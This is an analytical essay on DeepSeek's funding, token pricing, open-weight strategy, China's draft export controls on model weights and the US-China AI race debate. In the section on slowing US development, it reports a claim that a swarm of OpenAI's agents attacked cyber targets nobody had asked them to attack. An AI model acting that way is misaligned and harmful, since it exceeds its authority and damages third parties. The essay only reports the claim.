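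This fits Tech Times' claim about mid-tier models better than any claim about the best ones. Chinese competition is probably not the only cause, because American labs also compete with each other and keep finding cheaper ways to run their models.

Some observers expected far worse for the American labs. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which nobody would buy a model that cost more or did less than DeepSeek's. It also mentions doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. Investors still bought into Anthropic's listing three months later.

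### How DeepSeek earns money from free models

DeepSeek earns most of its revenue from developers who use the models on its servers, while its chatbot is free, according to Clubic's *DeepSeek : l'IA chinoise vise un chiffre d'affaires de 1 milliard* (2026). In the leaked minutes, as published by 虎嗅网, Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in ten months. At that rate, a server would earn 3.6 times its purchase price over three years, or six times over five.

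Linas, a finance newsletter, describes the rule as a roughly sixfold profit and finds it consistent with the 545% theoretical margin DeepSeek published in early 2025, which means revenue of 6.45 times cost. The rule comes close to that only if the servers last five years, stay busy throughout and use free electricity. Over three years the profit would still be very high, at 260% before running costs. Neither figure includes research or training costs.

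The 545% margin is also a poor guide to what DeepSeek actually earned. It was based on daily revenue of $562,027, which ChinaTalk treats as real income from R1. At that rate DeepSeek would take in $205 million a year, but its revenue for all of 2025 was only about $7 million, a tenth of its revenue in the first seven months of 2026. The calculation probably counted a great deal of free use as if it were paid.

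Liang also told investors that demand hardly responded to price. If DeepSeek doubled its prices, he said, customers would use about as many tokens as before and revenue would nearly double. If it cut prices further, use would barely grow, because everyone could already afford the models. He presented the low prices as restraint, and described colleagues cheering in the company chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been.

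Three months after the meeting, DeepSeek tested his view of demand by raising output prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level. By September its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

Most customers must have stayed, as Liang predicted. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, saw demand growing as well, in Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?* But the higher prices would have doubled revenue even with steady use, so demand probably grew little, if at all. Use may have grown more if most of the revenue comes from input tokens, since their price rose less.

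According to the summary that 虎嗅网 printed above the minutes, Liang thought annualised revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. If so, the lab was close to covering its costs by September, not counting the data centres it now plans.

### Competition from DeepSeek's own weights

Open weights limit DeepSeek's prices as well as OpenAI's. Liang was not worried about this in May. He said it would cost Alibaba or Tencent several times as much as DeepSeek to run DeepSeek's models, and his only fear was that others would fail to get them running at all. iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) includes this last remark in its selection from the minutes.

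Other companies have since managed it, and charge less. Doubleword's output price for V4 Flash, $0.18, is less than a third of DeepSeek's August price for quiet hours and below the $0.28 that DeepSeek charged before the increase. The price of the newer V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, moved between $0.108 and $0.60 per million output tokens within ten days in November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). overfeed.news attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own list price was $0.60 or more, so the lower quotes most likely came from other hosts.

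These hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers. DeepSeek keeps an advantage in running AI agents, a growing kind of work. An agent rereads the same material at every step, and sellers charge much less for text the system has just processed. For an agent that reads 10 million tokens, 95% of them repeats, and writes 100,000, DeepSeek charges about 16 cents off-peak with V4.1 Flash, while Doubleword charges about 25 cents with the older V4 Flash. Doubleword charges half as much as DeepSeek for the thousand reports, where nothing repeats.

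Tencent may be a more serious rival, because it can afford to earn nothing from its Hy4 model. The Korean site OhmyNews reports that Tencent expects to make its money from cloud services and WeChat. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 under a similarly permissive licence in August and has promised to release the weights of the finished version. It is also one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.

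### Tokens and dollars

Global Times reported that V4.1 Flash processed 19.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between 21 and 27 September, up 24% from the week before, making it the platform's most used model for the second week running. Newspapers often cite such rankings as evidence that Chinese models are winning.

OpenRouter leaves out most of the market. It does not count companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through a large cloud provider, people who use ChatGPT and other apps, or anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines. Its customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than most buyers do. The ranking also counts tokens, and people use more of them when they are cheap.

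The top model's week on OpenRouter was worth little compared with Anthropic's revenue. If DeepSeek had sold all 19.6 trillion tokens itself at $1.20 per million, its highest rate for V4.1 Flash, it would have earned $23.5 million. Most of the tokens were surely input, which is priced at a fraction of that rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $3.75 million an hour, so it took in more than $23.5 million every seven hours.

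DeepSeek's total sales are also much smaller than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its annualised revenue in September was $1 billion, which Anthropic took in about every 11 days in the first half of the year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, 40 times what DeepSeek earns in a quarter at its September rate.

A cheap model can take more business from competitors than its developer's revenue shows. If a customer moves the thousand reports from Opus 5 to V4.1 Flash, Anthropic loses $75 in revenue and DeepSeek gains $2.10, or nothing if the customer downloads the weights instead.

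DeepSeek's sales cannot have replaced proprietary sales at a rate of $36 for every dollar, because its $1 billion would then have replaced $36 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire annual revenue at its first-half rate. Most of DeepSeek's sales must therefore be for work that nobody would have bought at American prices, or to customers American labs could not serve, such as those in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell. Open models have made American labs cut some prices, but these figures do not show that open models have taken a large part of the labs' business.

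### What China gains from open models

In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati called the speech one of Xi's most significant public statements on AI, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China pointed to his renewed commitment to open-source AI.

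Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on the "Chinese stack", meaning Chinese models and the chips and software they run on. She thinks Xi is betting that developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made without them. China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai for such countries, and its planning agency has promised them scientific "public goods". Schaefer calls this offer more attractive than most, but she notes that earlier Chinese bodies for governing technology had little success, and she wants to see more countries join.

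Open weights remove some of the obstacles to using a Chinese model abroad. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because the company would not properly explain what it did with users' data, which it stores in China. But a firm in Milan that runs the weights on its own machines sends no data to China.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry about American services, which can be switched off, unlike a model they have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Washington has since lifted the restriction on Fable.

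Downloaded weights give Beijing little hold over the people who use them. It could withhold the next model, which would matter to anyone who needs the latest abilities, but it cannot take back V4. Customers can also replace DeepSeek fairly easily. Its online price list, *Models & Pricing*, gives one address for programs written for OpenAI's service and another for programs written for Anthropic's, so a developer can switch to DeepSeek or back by changing a few settings. DeepSeek follows American standards in this respect, and China has a better chance of setting its own in the software for Chinese chips.

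Users can download the weights for free but must pay for the machines to run them. Holding V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters in memory takes at least five chips with 64 gigabytes each. Many users in poorer countries will therefore rent the model from a host. If the host is DeepSeek or Huawei, China earns money and may gain influence. But the host may equally be an American company. Amazon already offers Z.ai's models on its cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

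American companies can use Chinese models as freely as anyone else. A California start-up that replaces Opus with DeepSeek saves money it can spend on its own product, so a loss for Anthropic is partly a gain for other American firms. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), says open release also helps Chinese labs by letting them enlist developers all over the world to test and improve their models. But those developers publish most of their improvements, and American labs can read them.

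### American warnings and American open models

American companies have warned about DeepSeek for different reasons. The warning from Nvidia's Jensen Huang is about Huawei's hardware, and a DeepSeek model that everyone ran on Nvidia chips would not threaten his company.

According to Tech Times, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that models distilled from American ones could help authoritarian governments with cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. Publishing the weights makes little difference to the Chinese government, which could presumably use DeepSeek's models either way. It matters more to other governments and to criminals, who can download a model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it competes with DeepSeek for customers.

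One American response is to publish weights too. Meta did so for years with its Llama models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Nvidia is now working with AI developers to make open models more widely available. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since it sells chips to whoever runs the models.

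OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker incentive to publish open models, since a good free model would compete with the ones they sell. This may be why Schaefer could still write in July that there were no cheap, open American alternatives. If an American company published one as good as V4.1 Flash, many foreign users could switch to it within hours, and China's influence through open models would shrink just as fast.

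### Liang's choice came before the state's

DeepSeek adopted its open-source policy when Liang's hedge fund was paying for everything. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Liang called open source "cultural, not just commercial" and said it attracted talented people. GZERO Media relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he hesitated to accept outside money because it might change this policy. DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence before the first funding round closed.

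Before that round, Liang told investors that he would continue to build open models, The Decoder reported. In iFeng's extracts from the minutes, he goes further and promises that even the strongest model will be open, because he sees no advantage in closing it. Reuters, relying on Yicai's account of the same transcript, wrote only that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. No report mentions a contract binding DeepSeek to do so.

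In the text from 虎嗅网, Liang bases his commercial argument on the size of the AI market. A traditional software company with sales of a few billion dollars could lose nearly all of them by giving its product away. But AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, which Liang thinks is too much for any company to keep to itself. He argues that a lab that tried would meet resistance, so one that limits its own share is more likely to succeed.

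The conclusion does not quite follow, because even if nobody can own all of AI, a lab that gives away its weights may end up with a smaller share than one that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic also share the market with others, but without publishing their best models. Liang's better argument is about the effect on his staff, who want people to use their work. DeepSeek raised its first outside money largely to keep them.

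DeepSeek was already releasing open-weight models when the state invested. The National AI Fund may have invested partly for that reason, but it may also have wanted a stake in China's most famous AI company or a good customer for Huawei's chips. One investment is not enough to show which reason mattered. A record of state funds choosing open labs over equally good closed ones would be better evidence, but nobody has published such a comparison.

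Xi's speech is much stronger evidence of official support for open models than a 0.4% stake in DeepSeek. But Beijing has not opposed closed models. Alibaba and ByteDance, whose models are among the most widely used in China, offer both kinds.

### Beijing's draft controls on weights

In May TNW doubted whether DeepSeek could keep releasing its models so openly with a state fund as its lead investor. The fund did not become the lead investor, but a ministry can restrict what DeepSeek publishes even if it owns no shares in the company.

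Within weeks of the first round, China's Ministry of Commerce began to consider limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. In July Reuters reported, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that the ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. An exporter would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

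- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar quality

ChinaTalk points out that no DeepSeek model has reached 2 trillion parameters and that no Chinese model released by 20 October had used 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek's small model, V4.1 Flash, has ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench and first on OpenRouter, so it already qualifies under the condition about rankings if officials accept either one.

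The ministry says it does not want to stop open releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already public would fall outside the controls, and that exports involving open-source development would get licences automatically once the company had registered. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) cautions in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that these concessions are only proposals so far. The duty to register is already in force and covers anyone who licenses model weights for use abroad.

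It is still unclear whether posting weights on a public website counts as such an export. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to posting weights online. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of registration as unsettled.

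The draft is less strict on proprietary services than on open weights. According to a Reuters report that Shivam cites, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and developer services without a licence. A lab that keeps its weights secret and sells access from servers in China would therefore have less paperwork than one that gives them away. That is odd for a government that is supposed to have bet on open models, unless officials like the popularity of these models but also want to be able to hold back the most powerful ones. Thorbecke reads it this way in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* and concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

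### Alibaba closes a model

Alibaba has already shown that a company may close a model for its own reasons. In August it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its most powerful line. Three months later it launched a preview of Qwen4-Max without weights, a parameter count or any plan to open the model. OhmyNews reported that customers can use it only through a monthly subscription, which costs 39 to 312 yuan and also covers Alibaba's coding and office software. The site sees this as a way to tie customers to Alibaba's products.

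The launch came a month after the draft controls, so Alibaba may also have wanted to avoid the question of a licence. No report describes an official request, and the commercial explanation is sufficient. Schaefer had said in July that each generation of models costs more to train, so labs need more revenue, and selling exclusive access is a tempting way to get it.

DeepSeek will face the same pressure. At the end of the second round, its investors valued it at about 90 times its annualised revenue. They will expect sales to grow enormously, but other hosts take some of those sales whenever DeepSeek publishes a model.

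The new money may keep DeepSeek's models open for a time, because a lab with $23 billion can afford to give away a model whose revenue it would otherwise need to fund the next one. Tencent's money helps with this as much as the state's does. Liang's control is a further protection, since no group of shareholders can outvote him, but it also means that nobody could stop him if he decided to close a model.

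DeepSeek's next model, V5, will probably be the first difficult case for officials. ChinaTalk expects it to exceed 2 trillion parameters. If the draft has become law by the time V5 is released, DeepSeek will need a licence to publish the weights abroad. How officials handle the application will be better evidence of what the state wants from open models than its investment has been.

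## American policy and the idea of a race

In June 2026, Brookings' US–China podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of two members of President Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither explained in the clips what the winner would get, and that depends on which of at least three contests they had in mind.

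### Three contests called a race

One contest is to build the most capable AI systems first. DW describes a view in Washington that whoever controls these systems will probably dominate militarily, economically and technologically. But a rival a few months behind will soon have the same abilities, so coming first matters only if the leader can use those months to gain a lasting advantage.

The most likely way to do that is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor. Suppose this doubles the speed of research at any lab whose models are good enough, and a Chinese lab reaches that point seven months after an American one. In those seven months the American lab makes 14 months of progress at the old rate, so the gap in ability doubles even though the lag is still seven months.

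Another contest is to put AI to work throughout the economy. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that this, rather than AGI, was the goal of Chinese policymakers. Their AI Plus programme promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. Success would mean faster growth and better services. This contest has no end point, and both countries could succeed at once. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong thinks China should aim to stay roughly level with the United States in the most urgent areas, according to Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. He contrasts this with what he sees as an American wish for total victory.

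The United States and China are also competing to get the rest of the world to build on their chips and models. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Winning this contest would give China the kind of hold over foreign developers that Nvidia has through CUDA. One side's gain is more often the other's loss in this contest, although many countries will probably use technology from both.

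DeepSeek's financing bears most directly on the contest for capability, because Liang wants to build AGI and needs compute to do it. His planned data centre full of Huawei chips also matters for the contest over whose technology the world uses. The money matters least for spreading AI through China's economy. DeepSeek's models were cheap and free to download before the state invested, and a hospital or factory that wants to use them mostly needs its own engineers.

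Which country is ahead depends on what a user needs to do. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* defines a lead as a set of tasks that a skilled user can do with one country's products but not with the other's. By that definition, the United States leads in the hardest tasks, and China leads in tasks that require a strong model users can run on their own machines without the developer's permission.

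### From a state cheque to American policy

The argument that connects DeepSeek's financing to American policy makes four claims:

1. The Chinese state finances DeepSeek.
2. Beijing is therefore racing to build the most capable AI.
3. The United States must therefore tighten its restrictions on China.
4. It also cannot afford to slow its own AI development.

The Chinese state has helped finance DeepSeek, but private investors and Liang supplied more than four-fifths of the money, and the state's only known voting rights come from a stake of about 0.4%.

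The claim about Beijing's aims is much weaker. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes, but a country can lead in applications without having the most capable model. A government that wanted AGI above all else would probably treat DeepSeek differently, seeking a large say in the lab and steering scarce domestic chips to it. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei sold more of its new chips to the larger internet companies than it allocated to DeepSeek.

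Liang's ambitions do not show what the Chinese government wants, and the leaked minutes of his discussion with investors reveal almost nothing about Chinese policy. ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never come up in the minutes, although Liang talks at length about reaching it. The omission is striking because he also promises to publish his strongest model. But he and his investors were discussing money, and the minutes suggest that they did not press him on safety and that he did not raise it himself.

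Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai two months after that meeting is far better evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Arcesati found that it contains Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, and it is too early to know whether tighter rules will follow. Still, since Xi raised the risk in a keynote address, he is not obviously telling Chinese labs to reach AGI at any cost.

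A better version of the argument doesn't depend on Beijing's intentions. Even if DeepSeek built an extremely capable system for Liang's own reasons, Chinese officials could demand to use it because the lab is in Hangzhou. This is a serious worry, but it would be just as serious if the state had never bought a share in DeepSeek.

The same is true of the case for tighter restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important", in an essay ChinaTalk quoted when interviewing him. At the time, DeepSeek had no outside investors. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

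Anthropic repeated the argument in a policy paper in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an analysis in which Huawei's total compute is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, denying China foreign chips matters a great deal, whoever pays for them. State money strengthens the case for denying them only if it buys compute that DeepSeek could not otherwise have afforded, and private investors were competing to fund the company.

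People who agree that there is a race also disagree widely about what policy should follow from it. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen invoked a Chinese victory in an essay against AI safety regulation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang uses the rivalry to argue for selling China more chips, and Anthropic uses it to argue for selling fewer. All of them have a commercial interest in the policy they favour. That is a reason to examine each policy separately instead of accepting it as a consequence of the race, though it doesn't make them wrong.

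### How far the United States could slow down

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, arguing against slowing down. He said the United States was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used it to make models safer.

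But Amodei also set a limit, in a passage that Qian quotes. He argued that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The lead should therefore be as large as possible. To that end, Amodei wants curbs on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

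In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Amodei therefore rejects the claim that the United States cannot slow down. He argues that its lead gives it room to be cautious. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected this, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since the plan makes American restraint conditional on Chinese labs accepting tighter chip controls.

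How much of their lead American labs would lose in a slowdown depends on how much Chinese labs rely on them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By that estimate, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by past experience should put them 13 months ahead. Distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the lag that evaluators observe.

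A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth roughly three and a quarter months. If American labs gave up half their compute, their 13-month advantage from compute would fall to nine and three-quarter months. If distillation still offset six and a half of those months, they would be a little over three months ahead, half of today's lead. If they gave up three-quarters of their compute, the lead would disappear.

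Slowing American AI development could shrink the US lead by less than expected, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from if American models improved more slowly. ChinaTalk makes the same point about holding finished models back for safety tests. If American labs released each model six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to distil it, so the gap between the best models each country has built might not change much. Customers would see a smaller gap, however, because the best American models would not yet be released.

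The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of this calculation. Graham Webster of Transpacifica insists that Chinese models contain real innovation, and the two governments disagree about how much distillation contributes. If Chinese labs depend on American ones less than the Institute for Progress thinks, an American slowdown will slow them less. But the calculation does not support the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, and it does not include DeepSeek's new shareholders. The financing affects how far the United States can slow down only to the extent that DeepSeek turns the money into compute.

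### Qian's objection and the best reply

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the answer was "the larger, the better".

In her December 2026 essay, Qian argues that evaluations cannot settle the matter because people who fear losing to China always have another reason to worry. Of the six common reasons she examines, three concern what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three concern what comes out of it (commercial success, use of open models, and adoption across the economy). She thinks that in each case Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, or a few examples for the whole picture.

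A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and Chinese companies rarely share the data they collect with one another.

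Qian's case on electricity is less convincing. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but she objects that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. A company building a data centre needs to know how much spare power it can get and how soon, and neither figure measures that. Her other objection, that China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn extra electricity into compute, is much better.

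DeepSeek's funding fits her pattern well. The 156.5 billion yuan is a resource, the plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips is an ambition, and DeepSeek is one example of a Chinese lab. None of these is a model as good as the best American ones.

The strongest reply is that by the time anyone can prove parity, it may be too late to act. Anthropic warned in its May paper that there was only a limited time to set the terms of the competition (quoted in lcbackerblog, 2026). Evaluators can test a Chinese model only after its release, and by then the chips that trained it have been running for months. New export controls cannot recall those chips, but they affect the models that labs will train next year or the year after. If recursive self-improvement also makes every month of lag matter more, a government that waits for parity might decide too late to make a difference. Chhabra told the Senate committee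 that such a delay had already happened once, because the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

This is a good reason to act on early signs, but only those that predict ability, such as chip deliveries, the size of training runs and the efficiency of Huawei's hardware. A state fund's shareholding hardly predicts ability, since it doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek has or how well the lab uses it.

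The reply also answers only part of Qian's case. It supports export controls, but her main complaint is that fear of China has become a standing excuse for not regulating the speed of American AI development. A government could tighten export controls and slow its own labs at the same time, as Amodei proposes. If it is dangerous to wait for proof of the threat from Chinese parity, it is also dangerous to wait for proof that an AI system could escape its developers' control.

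In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long. Without answers, no lead would ever be large enough for the United States to give up part of it.

### What the shareholding changes for users

People outside China who use DeepSeek's app or servers send their data to a company subject to Chinese law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies collect data for an investigation. Both laws already applied to DeepSeek when Liang was its only backer. The National AI Fund's shares give the fund no right to customers' data, and the security agencies did not need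 the fund to obtain that data.

Someone who runs the weights privately avoids this problem and should worry instead about the model's behavior, including faults and political bias from training. They can't learn much about that from the fund's stake either.

The shareholding matters more where a foreign law depends on who owns a company or whether a state supports it. The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, for example, requires companies bidding for public contracts worth at least €250 million to report large financial contributions from non-EU states, which can include money from state-owned companies. DeepSeek would have had little to report before June 2026.

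### What American measures cite

Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January 2025, 11 days after the release of R1. New York and Virginia did the same within two weeks, and New York's governor cited foreign surveillance and censorship. In December 2025 Congress went further in the annual defence act, which names DeepSeek and High-Flyer among the developers whose AI the Pentagon must keep off its systems. The Chinese state did not yet hold a stake in DeepSeek when these measures were adopted, so none of them can have been based on state ownership.

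On 18 December 2025, Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025), a group of Republican lawmakers, asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. They cited a State Department official who had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. The official had also accused the lab of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around chip controls. The lawmakers added that Chinese police were building DeepSeek's models into surveillance systems.

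Militaries can procure systems that use an open-weight model without its developer's involvement, so procurement records alone don't show whether DeepSeek took part. The official's claim that DeepSeek willingly helps the military is more serious, but the letter gives little public evidence for it. The letter does cite state money as grounds for listing another company, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and its first point against Hua Hong is an investment by the Big Fund.

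The Commerce Department keeps a separate blacklist, the Entity List, and American suppliers need a licence, which they usually don't get, to sell to any company on it. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported on 17 June that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By that date, the press had been reporting the state fund's interest in DeepSeek for six weeks. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, attributed the planned listing to DeepSeek's alleged contribution to China's military and intelligence services.

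DeepSeek was apparently still not on the Entity List in late November. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department then added seven companies, including the Singapore firm Megaspeed and a unit of Alibaba, over the risk that they would divert chips. The previous additions were in October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

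| Measure | Outcome for DeepSeek | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| New York device ban, February 2025 | In force | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Lawmakers' request for a 1260H listing, December 2025 | Not on the June 2026 list | Military procurement, chip evasion, police use |
| Proposed Entity List entry, June 2026 | Approved by a panel, then held back | Support for the military and intelligence services |
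| Threats to block or sanction Chinese models, July 2026 | Threats only | Alleged theft of intellectual property |
| Security agencies' advisory, September 2026 | Named among six companies | Distillation |

State ownership is not among the grounds for any of these measures. It could become one in future, most likely for the 1260H list. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, gives a reason for each entry. The only reason given for China Mobile and China Telecom is that they are owned and controlled by SASAC, the Chinese government body that holds the state's shares in its largest companies. Tencent is listed for an indirect affiliation with the military, and CATL for affiliations with SASAC and the industry ministry.

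All four have now invested in DeepSeek. China Mobile's part in the second round may therefore matter more to whether the Pentagon lists DeepSeek than the National AI Fund's vote. SASAC now indirectly holds about 1.3% of DeepSeek through China Mobile. The Pentagon's notice describes several companies as indirectly owned by SASAC without giving the size of the stake. One of them is Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker controlled by its founder.

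A court might overturn a listing based only on such a thin connection. Moolenaar and colleagues recall that in 2021 a federal judge threw out an earlier designation of the phone maker Xiaomi because the government had not adequately shown that the military owned, controlled or was affiliated with it. The law has since become broader and, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, now also covers companies that contribute to the defence industry and receive assistance or policy guidance from the Chinese government.

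Listing under Section 1260H would have little immediate effect on DeepSeek. The list bars the Pentagon from contracting with the companies on it, but the Pentagon already has to avoid DeepSeek's models. Other Americans can still do business with listed companies, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List*. The larger risk is that DeepSeek could later be added to a Treasury list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy, which would keep them from buying its shares even after it goes public in Shanghai. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the COINS Act requires the president to report every two years on whether companies on the 1260H list also belong on the Treasury list.
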